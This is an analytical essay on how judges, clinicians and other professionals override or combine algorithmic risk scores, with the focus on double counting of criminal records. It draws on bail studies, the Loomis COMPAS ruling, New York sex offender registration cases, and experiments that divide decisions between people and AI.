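Using a fact twice is not always a mistake. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, reports that judges who used the Public Safety Assessment described reviewing past crimes and violence to decide how blameworthy a defendant was. One conviction can bear on both blame and risk, which are different questions. It is double counting only if the judge uses the conviction twice to estimate the same risk.

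### Overrides in one large city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on overrides. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had its own tool, which resembles the Public Safety Assessment and also gives scores from 1 to 6. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants.

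Judges there usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The report listed the scores, every fact behind them, and other details such as the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from the pretrial officer. The overlap between the judges' information and the scores' inputs was therefore large, and the researchers could see most of what the judges saw. The law also required judges to consider only the risk of "misconduct", meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

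| Tool's recommendation | Released by the judge | Misconduct among those released | Detained by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 28,208 | 14% | 3,784 |
| Detain | 3,142 | 29% | 2,721 |

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. These figures depend on whether defendants could pay bail as well as on what judges intended. Of the high-risk defendants who were released, 82% had paid money bail, and the low-risk defendants in jail include people who could not pay. Some overrides may therefore have happened only because a judge misjudged what a defendant could afford.

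### What would the detained defendants have done?

Nobody can observe misconduct by people in jail, the selective labels problem again. Angelova and colleagues got round it by using the fact that, within a given shift, chance largely determined which judge heard a case:

1. They took all defendants whose detailed score was low enough for a recommendation of release, about 84.5% of the total.
2. For each judge, they calculated what share of this group the judge released, and how many of those released committed misconduct.
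3. They drew a line through the results for the 62 judges and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone in the group. At that point, the misconduct rate would be 13.8%.
4. They repeated this for other cut-offs. The tool's estimated misconduct rate ran from 11.5% if it released 69% of defendants to 14.7% if it released all of them.
5. They compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate.

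For example, if a judge released 84.5% of defendants and 16% of those released committed misconduct, that judge did 2.2 percentage points worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate. Using the same release rate matters because a judge who agrees with the tool about who is riskier, but is more willing to take risks, will also override it, yet will do no worse than the tool in this comparison.

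On average, the defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the tool's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better.

The table shows where the loss came from. Judges would have matched the tool only if the low-risk defendants they detained had been about as dangerous as the high-risk ones they released, 29% of whom committed misconduct. The extended line implies that the detained low-risk defendants were roughly as safe as the low-risk defendants whom judges released.

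The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is fairly secure. Between 74% and 98% of judges did worse in every check that used the random assignment of judges, including those that counted only missed court dates or only violent crime. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. This claim is much weaker, because the share fell to 41% under another method and to 20% when only missed court dates counted. It also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. That estimate implies that only about 9% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points either way, and at the upper end the share of detained defendants would be about 20%.

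### What did the better judges do differently?

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10%, so the researchers compared the 19 judges most likely to have beaten the tool with the other 43. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, for defendants with similar records. Experience, party and legal training did not clearly predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were less likely to be among the 19.

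To find out whether the better judges had private information, the researchers trained a program to predict each group's decisions from the facts that both the judges and the tool had. They then estimated what would have happened if the judges had always decided as predicted.

| Difference from the tool's misconduct rate, in percentage points | All judges | 19 better judges | Other 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
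| Total | +2.4 | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| Explained by how they used shared facts | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Not explained by shared facts | +1.9 | −1.7 | +2.8 |

Both groups used the shared facts slightly less well than the tool did. Other influences improved the decisions of the 19 and worsened those of the 43. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the better judges drew on relevant private information, while the others mostly added noise.

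This is suggestive, but luck would produce the same pattern. The researchers chose the 19 for their good results, and good luck would appear in the part of those results that shared facts don't explain. Luck can't explain all of it, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. It is also unclear what the private information was. Other facts from the written reports, such as homelessness or an out-of-state address, explained almost none of the better judges' advantage when the program could use them.

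Some of that advantage may come from the release conditions judges set. The better judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, while the others relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge can outperform the tool without being better at telling who is dangerous. In a survey that 28 judges completed, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and finances, and less to race and gender.

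The groups also seem to have reacted differently to alarming news. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, that judge's release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by an average of 5.4 points over the next four shifts. The rate fell by 5.6 points among the 43 judges and not at all among the 19, though the difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). Release rates fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. Misconduct did not detectably fall, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little.

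### Were these judges double counting?

A judge who counts the whole record twice would probably follow the score too closely, because the record would outweigh anything else the judge knows. Such a judge would rarely override the score or release high-risk defendants. These judges instead released more than half of the people who would have been detained under the tool. Some may have made the opposite mistake and dismissed high scores as information they already had, as some child-protection workers did.

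Judges could still have double-counted particular facts. Being on parole or probation already raises a defendant's score in this city. Yet among defendants with the same score, the better judges were 12.5 points less likely to release those already on parole or probation, and the other judges were 14.5 points less likely. The study left out defendants whom another authority had ordered held, so such orders don't explain the gap. The judges may have counted this fact twice, or they may have believed that the score gave it too little weight.

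Other shared facts don't show this pattern. With the score held constant, each additional past arrest lowered the chance of release by at most 0.3 percentage points. Both groups gave parole and probation extra weight, so that extra weight can't explain why one group did so much worse.

The table of differences also suggests that double counting was not the main problem. Misuse of shared facts, including double counting, accounts for about 0.5 of the 2.4 points, and the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. The estimate could also be too low, because the program learned each group's habits rather than each judge's. If one judge always overweights old convictions and another always overweights missed court dates, much of the damage would be counted in the unexplained part.

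Evidence from New York also suggests that judges don't double count. Rambachan and Ludwig found that the busy judges there who made systematic mistakes underreacted to differences in risk. They treated defendants whose records implied a low risk of missing court too much like those whose records implied a high risk, whereas double counting a record would exaggerate such differences. Always following a statistical rule would have done at least as well as these judges did, under a range of assumptions about the harm of detention. The data end in 2013, before New York changed its bail laws.

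### The Dane County trial

Unlike these comparisons, the Dane County trial shows what happens when a judge gains access to a score, because it randomised access. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who did not stay out of trouble.

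The first kind of error can't be observed directly, but random assignment lets us estimate whether the score made it more or less common. Suppose that 80 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows the real number, but random assignment should make it about the same with and without the score. If 60 of those 80 got signature bonds when the judge had no score, the other 20 got cash bail unnecessarily. If 63 got signature bonds when the judge had the score, only 17 got cash bail unnecessarily. The score would have prevented three such errors per 100 defendants, and the difference would still be three if the true number were 75 or 85.

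In the real data, access to the score left the judge's error rate unchanged. It did alter some decisions, as these shares calculated from the published counts show:

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge had no score | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

The judge became more lenient where the tool was lenient and stricter where it was strict, without becoming more accurate. Double counting would produce this pattern, since the score would reinforce what the judge had already concluded from the record. Simple deference to the tool would produce it too, and the trial didn't record the judge's opinion before the score appeared. The earlier analysis in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* found hints that the score made the judge stricter with men it rated as risky but more lenient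 with women whatever their risk, which double counting would not explain.

A recommendation can also change decisions without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, presumably because a judge who followed the tool can share the blame if something goes wrong.

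In Dane County the tool alone did worse than the judge, the reverse of the result in the mid-Atlantic city. A large language model also did worse than the judge. But the Dane County tool was stricter than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. When most defendants would behave well, a stricter rule requires bail unnecessarily more often, even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in strictness by comparing judges and the tool at the same release rate. The Dane County result is therefore evidence against the tool's threshold for cash bail, but not necessarily against its predictions.

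In *Man and Machine*, a review of mainly US research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They say there is limited evidence on when overrides help or harm.

### How judges explain their overrides

Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. The courts used different tools, but all four tools counted age, current and pending charges, and past arrests, convictions and missed court dates.

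Some judges took account of overlap without calling it that. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. The score was high, but Garcia dismissed it because it came from a long criminal history. Judge Brown looked for the reason behind a high score before deciding whether to agree with it, but when rushed sometimes went straight to the score without reading the file. Both habits limit double counting. A judge who traces a score to facts already considered can discount it, and a judge who hasn't read the file counts those facts only once, through the score.

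Judges also described information that the score didn't use. Garcia, a judge, worried that the score left out weapons and victims, and Esthappan later watched Garcia detain a low-scoring defendant who had allegedly carried a gun with an extended magazine. The weapon was new evidence in the sense that the tool had not used it, but interviews can't show whether it predicts a missed court date or another arrest.

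Judges also used the score in ways that had little to do with evidence. They cited it when it helped justify an unpopular release, and otherwise said they were deciding "despite" it. They feared news coverage if a defendant they released hurt someone, but faced no similar scrutiny for detaining someone harmless. This gives judges a reason to override recommendations of release even when the tool's estimate seems right.

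### Risk is not the only lawful consideration

An override that adds no information about risk can still be a good decision. The judges Esthappan interviewed had to impose the least restrictive conditions that would protect the public. In Dane County, the judge must weigh public safety and the efficient running of the court against the costs of jail. Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court and reasonably disagree about whether that justifies jail.

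The seriousness of a possible crime also matters. A judge might accept a substantial risk of shoplifting but not a small risk of a shooting, while a score for "any new arrest" counts both crimes equally. Angelova and colleagues tested this defence of judges by weighting each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. However, they used the lowest available cost for each type of crime, so all violence against people counted as assault. A judge who was good at preventing murders would have received little credit for it.

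The defence is also legally weak in that city, because judges there were supposed to consider only misconduct. Avoiding bad publicity is not a lawful aim anywhere. But at sentencing a judge may also consider deterrence and retribution, so a higher rate of reoffending than under a tool's decisions would not alone show that the judge had decided badly.

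## May a court or an expert count a fact that is already in the score?

A bail judge mainly considers risk, but a sentencing judge must also decide what the crime deserves. The sentencing judge may find an earlier conviction counted in several places.

A hypothetical 23-year-old man has pleaded guilty to stealing a car. He has one earlier conviction, for a burglary at 19, and was still on probation for it when he took the car.

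| Where the burglary appears | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sentencing guidelines | Raises his prior-record score, and so the recommended sentence |
| Risk tool: number of past arrests | Adds one |
| Risk tool: age at first arrest | Sets it at 19 |
| Risk tool: new charges while on probation | Adds one, since he was on probation only because of the burglary |
| The judge's own reading of his record | Suggests that he is dangerous |

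Suppose 30% of car thieves commit another crime within three years, and a record like the defendant's is twice as common among those who do as among those who don't. A judge who reads the record should put his risk at 46%. If his risk score is based only on that record, the estimate should stay at 46% after the judge sees the score. A judge who treats the score as new evidence, and so counts the record twice, would put the risk at 63%.

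Including all three items in the tool is not necessarily a mistake. A developer who estimates the weights of all the items together, from past cases, will weight each item only for the information it adds to the others. Double counting arises when someone sets the weights separately or adds the record to a score that already includes it.

### One fact, two questions

Suppose the guidelines recommend 12 months for a first car theft and 18 months for a man with this record, and the judge adds another six months because of the burglary. Whether that is double counting depends on why the guidelines added the first six months. If the reason was that repeat offenders deserve more blame, the judge could add time to protect the public without double counting. If the reason was that repeat offenders are more dangerous, adding time to protect the public counts the same risk twice. A single prior-record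 score doesn't separate the two reasons, so the judge may have no way to tell which applies.

A criminal record can add years to a sentence even when it is counted only once. The Sentencing Project's *Re Punished for the Past* (2026) reports that in Pennsylvania a record can add an average of two years and ten months to sentences of ten years or more. In Maryland, the guidelines recommend an average increase of 11 years and seven months.

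In *Commonwealth v. Stevens* (1986), the Pennsylvania Superior Court had to decide whether a prior record already counted in the guidelines score could also justify a sentence above the guidelines. A trial judge had sentenced Stevens to between two and a half and five years for retail theft. With his prior-record score of six, the guidelines recommended a minimum of 8 to 12 months, or up to 18 months in aggravated cases. The judge set a minimum a year longer than that 18-month limit, citing Stevens's constant trouble with the law since 1965 and the need to protect society.

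The Superior Court threw out the sentence because the trial judge had "accorded double weight to appellant's prior record". The court did not treat the protection of society as a separate reason to count the record again, presumably because the record was the only evidence that society needed protecting.

The rule in *Stevens* applies only when the record is the sole reason for leaving the guidelines. The Superior Court distinguished an earlier case, *Commonwealth v. Mills*, in which it had not accepted that the trial judge looked only at past convictions. A judge who gives one further reason may therefore be able to rely mainly on the record, because an appeal court can't see how much weight each reason had. According to The Sentencing Project, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission has since reduced the effect of criminal records in the guidelines, but this doesn't address the problem of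 judges counting the record again.

### What may a judge do with a COMPAS score?

COMPAS is a commercial risk tool that Wisconsin's corrections department adopted in 2012. It gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a new violent crime. The best-known ruling on its use at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

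Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, "your history, your history on supervision", and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled 11 years, the first six in confinement.

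The second and third reasons overlap heavily. According to the developer's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history. The report on Loomis listed 21 questions and answers, which recorded 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge had both Loomis's history on supervision and a score that software had calculated partly from that history.

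In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of past arrests did just as well as COMPAS. A sentencing judge normally has all four facts. COMPAS may still help a judge weigh them, but it seems to add few new ones.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score within limits:

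- They may use it to divert low-risk people from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision.
- They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- It may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe and effective.

The first two limits are hard to reconcile, since diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether he goes there. Presumably the justices meant that a court may rely on a low score to keep someone out of prison, but not on a high score to send him there. They reasoned that sentences also serve deterrence and retribution, which a forecast of new crimes doesn't measure.

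A judge who mentions COMPAS must also explain other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed". "Independently" means that the factors would justify the sentence without the score, not that they are conditionally independent of it. Loomis's record could meet this legal test, because a judge might well have refused him probation on the record alone. It could still fail the statistical test, because the score's agreement with the record confirmed very little.

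The trial judge had described using COMPAS to corroborate the court's other findings, but also said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly for that reason. The judge may have been right, but people can't easily tell what they would have decided without information they have already seen.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered that every presentence report with a COMPAS score carry warnings. Judges must be told that the developer keeps the formula secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have found racial disparities, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its designers did not intend it for sentencing. No warning is required about the possibility that the score repeats the criminal record in the same report, which seems as important as the other points for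 a judge about to weigh the score against the record.

Two justices wanted to say more about how judges should treat the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, which leaves unclear how much weight they should give a partly redundant score. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That discussion could cover which facts the score had already counted, though she did not propose this. She also complained that the lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS works, and that her colleagues had refused a brief from the company that made it.

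The ruling restricts how judges use the score, not how they use the facts behind it. A Wisconsin judge may not lengthen a sentence because COMPAS rates the defendant as high-risk, but may still consider the 12 arrests that helped produce the rating.

### Fifty points for one offence

New York has developed a more detailed rule for its sex offender register. Before a sex offender leaves prison, the state's Board of Examiners of Sex Offenders scores them on 15 risk factors. A total above 70 points normally means level two, and 110 or more means level three. A court then accepts or changes the level. People at level one generally stay on the register for 20 years, and those at higher levels stay for life. The assessment is meant to estimate danger, so a judge can't justify using a conviction a second time by saying that it shows how much the person is to blame.

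The sheet itself can count one earlier offence three times:

| Fact about the earlier sex offence | Points |
|---|---|
| He committed it (risk factor 9) | 30 |
| He was 20 or younger, and it was his first (risk factor 8) | 10 |
| It came less than three years before the new one (risk factor 10) | 10 |

In *People v. Neil Pietarniello* (2008), a New York appeal court considered the case of a man who had received points under factors 8 and 9 for the same old misdemeanour. The judges acknowledged that one offence could bring 50 points, almost half the total needed for level three. They still allowed the points under both factors, because the categories were "cumulative, not duplicative, predictors of re-offense". They noted that another ruling, *People v. Wilbert*, had reached the opposite conclusion. Later, in *People v. Pelletier*, the court also rejected a complaint of double counting over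 three other risk factors that drew on the same conduct.

The judges in *Pietarniello* were right that having offended and having started young are different facts, but the points given for each may still be the wrong size. Suppose an earlier sex offence doubles the odds of a new one, and an early start, taken alone, multiplies them by 1.5. People who start young have had more time to commit an earlier offence, so part of that 1.5 may reflect the earlier offence. Among people who all have an earlier offence, an early start might multiply the odds by only 1.2. The two facts together would then multiply the odds by 2.4, but a scoring sheet that gave each its full separate weight would multiply them by 3.

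To find out whether an early start adds to the prediction, one would have to compare people who began offending early with people who began late but have the same number of past offences. The *Pietarniello* decision quotes the guidelines on why each factor predicts reoffending, but gives no figures on how much each factor adds to the others.

### When a score stops counting

A court may move someone to a different level only because of a factor "of a kind, or to a degree" that the guidelines don't adequately take into account. A factor of a different kind is private information. In *People v O'Flaherty* (2005), the New York Appellate Division upheld a move from level two to level three because of the man's delusional and violently unpredictable behaviour, his continuing threats against the victim and an earlier arrest for sexual misconduct.

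The same court reversed such moves when judges had relied only on facts already in the score. The trial judge in *People v Mount* (2005) had cited an earlier conviction for sexual misconduct and a history of drug and alcohol abuse, but the man already had the maximum points for both. In *People v Foley* (2006), every factor that the Board and the judge cited already counted toward the man's score, so the court returned him to level one.

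The phrase "to a degree" is harder to apply. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, considered it on May 28, 2026, in *People v. Kenneth Townsend*. Townsend had grabbed a stranger outside Penn Station, his third sexual offence in less than eight years. He scored 65 points, which put him at level one, a lower risk rating than the level two he received after his second offence.

The sheet gives at most 30 points for past crimes. Any one of the man's three earlier convictions, two for sexual crimes and one for attempted robbery, would have earned him all 30, so the other two added nothing. He also got ten points for a recent crime, the same as someone who had stayed out of trouble for almost three years, though he had done so for only eight months. The Court of Appeals ruled that a criminal history the sheet has already scored can still justify a higher risk level when it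 is unusual to a degree that the guidelines don't account for.

This is sound as a matter of evidence, because moving Townsend up counts his second and third serious convictions for the first time without recounting his first. In *Mount*, the maximum score was a reason to leave the level alone. In *Townsend* and *People v Gonzalez*, it was a sign that something might be missing from the score. Gonzalez had several violent felony convictions as well as sexual ones. The cases are compatible if Mount's history was roughly what the maximum was designed for, and the short opinion in his case cites only one earlier conviction.

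The correct adjustment may still be smaller than it seems. Suppose half the people with maximum points for past crimes have one serious conviction and reoffend 10% of the time, while the other half have three and reoffend 20% of the time. The average risk for people with maximum points is then 15%. A judge who learns that a man with maximum points has three convictions should raise the estimate from 15% to 20%, rather than add the full effect of three convictions to a figure that already includes part of it.

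By the same logic, a man with only one should come down to 10%. But his history is ordinary, so he would probably struggle to show that the sheet had overstated his risk to an unusual degree. If courts correct underestimates more readily than overestimates, the register will overstate risk on average. Changing someone's level is also a blunt correction. Townsend was six points short of level two, and moving him up extended his time on the register from 20 years to life.

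### Zero points, and points in the wrong direction

The sheet can also lose information at the bottom of a scale. It adds points only if a person's home or job after release is inappropriate, for example because it gives easy access to victims, so a man with no job and a man with an excellent one can both score zero.

On the same day as *Townsend*, the Court of Appeals decided in *People v. Hikeem Green* that a zero doesn't stop a court from treating steady work or strong family support as a reason for a lower level. Green had been free for three and a half years and had gone from delivering food to running his own trucking business. He still lost because the lower court had found his evidence too weak.

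Judge Michael Garcia agreed with the result but not with the new rule. Courts could already lower a level for someone who had led an exemplary life after release, and a job was part of the proof. Under the new rule, Garcia warned, a prisoner could win a lower level with plans for a job that he might lose within a day, and the state can't then ask to raise the level again. The same job could also now count twice in the defendant's favour, once as evidence of an exemplary life and once as a mitigating factor of its own, though Garcia did not put it that way.

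In a third decision from that day, covering *People v. Elijah Carnegie* and a companion case, the defendants argued that their youth should count in their favor, not against them. They had committed sex crimes at 19 and 18, and the sheet gave each man ten points for his age. They cited research that people who offend young are less likely to reoffend. The Court of Appeals refused to treat their youth as mitigating. It said they were disputing the policy behind the sheet, which was a matter for the legislature and the Board, and not pointing to anything unusual about themselves.

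The ten points did not change either man's presumptive level, since Carnegie would have had 75 without them and his fellow defendant 115. For others, they could make the difference between 20 years and life. In a separate opinion, Judge Caitlin Halligan examined the four papers that the guidelines cite for this factor, all from the 1980s and early 1990s. One involved six adolescents, and another contained no data on how often adolescents reoffend. The Board revised its guidelines in 2006 but kept the scoring it had used since 1996.

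If the research is right, the error affects everyone who offended young, so it makes sense to correct the sheet rather than leave each judge to subtract the points. But nobody has changed the scoring in 30 years, which makes that argument less reassuring. A bill before the New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the correction law*, would revise the section that governs how the Board assesses risk. It was still in committee in March 2026.

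### Do experts improve a score by adjusting it?

The New York rule assumes that a person who looks beyond the score can sometimes improve on it. Psychologists have argued for years about whether this is true. An actuarial tool combines a fixed list of facts by a fixed rule. In an adjusted actuarial assessment, a clinician starts with the tool's result and changes it in light of other facts.

Adjusting a score is most justified when a rare fact outweighs everything on the tool's list. New York's guidelines give the example of a man whose total puts him at level three but who has a debilitating illness. No tool can include every such fact, because most are too uncommon for developers to estimate their effect. The *Loomis* decision explains that Wisconsin's corrections department allows for this and expects its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. The developer's guide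 encourages staff to override the score when they disagree with it.

The researchers behind the Static-99, a ten-item tool for predicting new sexual offences, give the opposite advice. They recommend against changing its results at all, even for a man with a low score who has committed very violent crimes. Kathleen Spencer Gore's dissertation, *Adjusted actuarial assessment of sex offenders*, argues that because adjustment takes more time and staff and lets in personal bias, those who favour it should have to show that it makes predictions significantly more accurate, not merely that it does no harm.

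The evidence so far mostly supports the critics. *Utilization and implications of the Static-99 in practice* found that clinicians who filled in the tool predicted reoffending with moderate accuracy, about as well as researchers did. In 30 cases the clinicians adjusted their ratings in their final judgment, and the adjusted ratings predicted worse than the original ones. Hanson, Harris and colleagues found that officers who supervise offenders agreed poorly about when to override the tool, and that their overrides slightly reduced its accuracy. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* also describes clinical observation as relatively ineffective at separating higher-risk from lower-risk people. This resembles the finding that most bail judges in one large city did worse than the tool they were overriding.

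However, thirty cases are very few. A Static-99 score of 3 corresponds to a 12% chance of another sexual offence within five years. At that rate, about four of the 30 people would have reoffended, so one or two different outcomes could have changed the result. The study is better evidence that clinicians' adjustments don't bring large gains than that they do harm.

### How much of this is double counting?

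Probably less than one might expect, because the usual measures of accuracy can't detect its simplest form. Researchers often judge risk tools by the AUC, which depends only on how a tool ranks people. Consider three people from a group in which 20% reoffend:

| Likelihood ratio of the score | Correct risk | Risk if the clinician counts the score twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
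| 2 | 33% | 50% |

A clinician who did this to everyone would exaggerate the differences between people but still rank them in the same order, so the AUC would not change. The mistake would do harm only in decisions that depend on a threshold. For example, a court that confines anyone with a risk above 40% would confine the third person because of the mistake.

Clinicians' adjustments make the ranking worse only if they treat people inconsistently or respond to the wrong things. Double counting can do this if it is selective, for instance if a clinician raises one man's rating because of his long record but leaves another man's alone. Double counting can also lower a rating. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.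 A clinician might reduce the score because his record contains no violence. But if past violence is one of the tool's inputs, which seems likely, the score already reflects that he has none.

Other explanations fit the same results. The officers' poor agreement suggests noise, since two people who adjust the same case differently can't both be right. Some clinicians may raise a rating because a past crime was horrifying, as the Static-99's developers seem to have feared. A horrifying past crime is a reason to worry about how bad a new one would be, but not necessarily evidence that a new one is likely. A higher rating can also help prevent the outcome it predicts if it leads to longer confinement or closer supervision, and a researcher would then count a useful adjustment as an error.

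Comparing accuracy before and after adjustment doesn't show whether an override repeated a fact already in the score or added a new one. Researchers would need to know which fact prompted each change and whether the tool had already used it. They could then calculate separate success rates for overrides based on a long record and overrides based on a new threat against a victim, instead of averaging the two together.

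## What reduces double counting?

The simplest remedy is to tell professionals which facts a tool has already counted and ask them to adjust its result only for facts it hasn't. Facts available to both the tool and the professional then affect the decision only once, through the score. Suppose a family's score corresponds to a 25% chance that the child will be removed, or odds of 1 to 3. The new allegation contains a detail that, among families with this score, is twice as common when a removal follows as when it doesn't. The screener should double the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%, without weighing the family's history again.

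People don't usually adjust scores this way. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. The researchers suspected that people would average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. They call this habit naive advice weighting.

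A made-up example shows why fixed weights fail. A shop's algorithm weighs past sales correctly and predicts 100 sales in each of two weeks, while the manager overestimates ordinary demand by 20. In the second week, only she knows that a street festival will add 60 sales.

| | Algorithm | Manager | Plain average | Algorithm plus what only she knows | Real sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
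| Festival week | 100 | 180 | 140 | 160 | 160 |

Her forecast deserves no weight in the first week and 75% in the second, so no fixed weight is right for both.

Participants did tend to average like this, and it raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even if they couldn't see how it combined them. In a third, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction using only their private information. That reduced error by 34%.

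Averaging is a different mistake from double counting, because averaging two estimates based on the same facts still counts those facts only once. The experiments show that people can learn to use private information better, but not that the same instruction stops them from adding up overlapping evidence. The instruction should help in principle, because people no longer have to weigh the shared facts themselves. The participants were not diagnosing patients or deciding bail cases.

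The instruction suits a tool with a short list of inputs, such as the nine facts in the Public Safety Assessment. It is much harder to follow with an image, because a radiologist who knows that the AI used the same X-ray still can't tell which parts of her impression the AI's output already reflects. Staff who know what raises a score can also manipulate it, which is partly why Allegheny County told its screeners so little about the inputs.

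A strict version of this rule would also stop people from catching mistakes in the tool's data. Because Allegheny's screeners had read the same records the tool used, they noticed that some scores were too low. The rule therefore needs an exception for wrong or misleading inputs, such as past reports that a parent made out of spite.

Accountability rules mostly allow this remedy, because a person still decides and a reviewer can compare the stated reason with the list of inputs. New York's rule on departures from its sex offender scores already works much like this. Wisconsin judges can't start from a COMPAS score and adjust it when deciding how severe a sentence should be, because they aren't allowed to use the score for that purpose.

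### Giving each case to the person or the program

Double counting can't happen if nobody combines the algorithm's opinion with the human's. Agarwal and colleagues used their X-ray data to calculate which patients a hospital should send to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's reading. The choice depended only on the AI's probability. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

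For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take part in more cases, up to 51%, usually without seeing the AI's reading. The plan with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having them read everything unaided.

The best plan assigns few cases to a radiologist working with the AI because that combination is rarely the best option. When the AI was almost sure that a finding was absent, seeing its reading made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI. Seeing its reading didn't save them time either. If radiologists could correctly combine the AI's reading with their own, the best plan would have them work with the AI far more often.

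The researchers calculated the effects of this plan but did not test it on radiologists. The calculation treats one finding at a time, while a real X-ray may raise several questions, and a radiologist who has to open the image for one of them saves little time on the others. Radiologists might also read X-rays differently if they knew the AI was handling the easy cases.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested such a plan in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, with members of the American public who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The method needs one curve showing people's accuracy at each probability the AI might show them. When a calibrated AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, following it will be right 80% of the time. The AI should decide if people who see that figure are right only 75% of the time, but people should decide if they are right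 more than 80% of the time.

The researchers estimated the curve from 1,501 people who each assessed 30 statements with help from GPT-4o. People did better than the AI when it was unsure. At an AI probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But the AI did better alone whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. New participants then tested several plans:

| Who decides | Correct |
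|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI helped, but showing people the AI's probability for their share made no detectable difference. When people had to decide every case, hiding the AI's advice would have led to worse decisions. Showing one of three signals, like a traffic light, worked about as well as showing the exact probability.

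The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which is usually false when their evidence overlaps with the AI's. Suppose a screen shows 50% in two situations. In the first, the AI's evidence favors neither answer. In the second, the AI's evidence settles the answer, but the screen doesn't show which answer it is. A person whose evidence is independent of the AI's will do equally well in both. A person with exactly the same evidence as the AI can only guess in the first but will always be right in the second.

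Overlap was small in the fact-checking experiment. The correlation between people's unaided judgments and the AI's was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. The method predicted that people would be right 67.3% of the time without the AI. The actual figure was 68.9%, probably higher because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. With complete overlap, the prediction should have been 73.5%. A hospital where radiologists and a program read the same images could make a much larger error if it used this method to predict the radiologists' unaided accuracy. It should measure that accuracy directly, as the X-ray experiment did.

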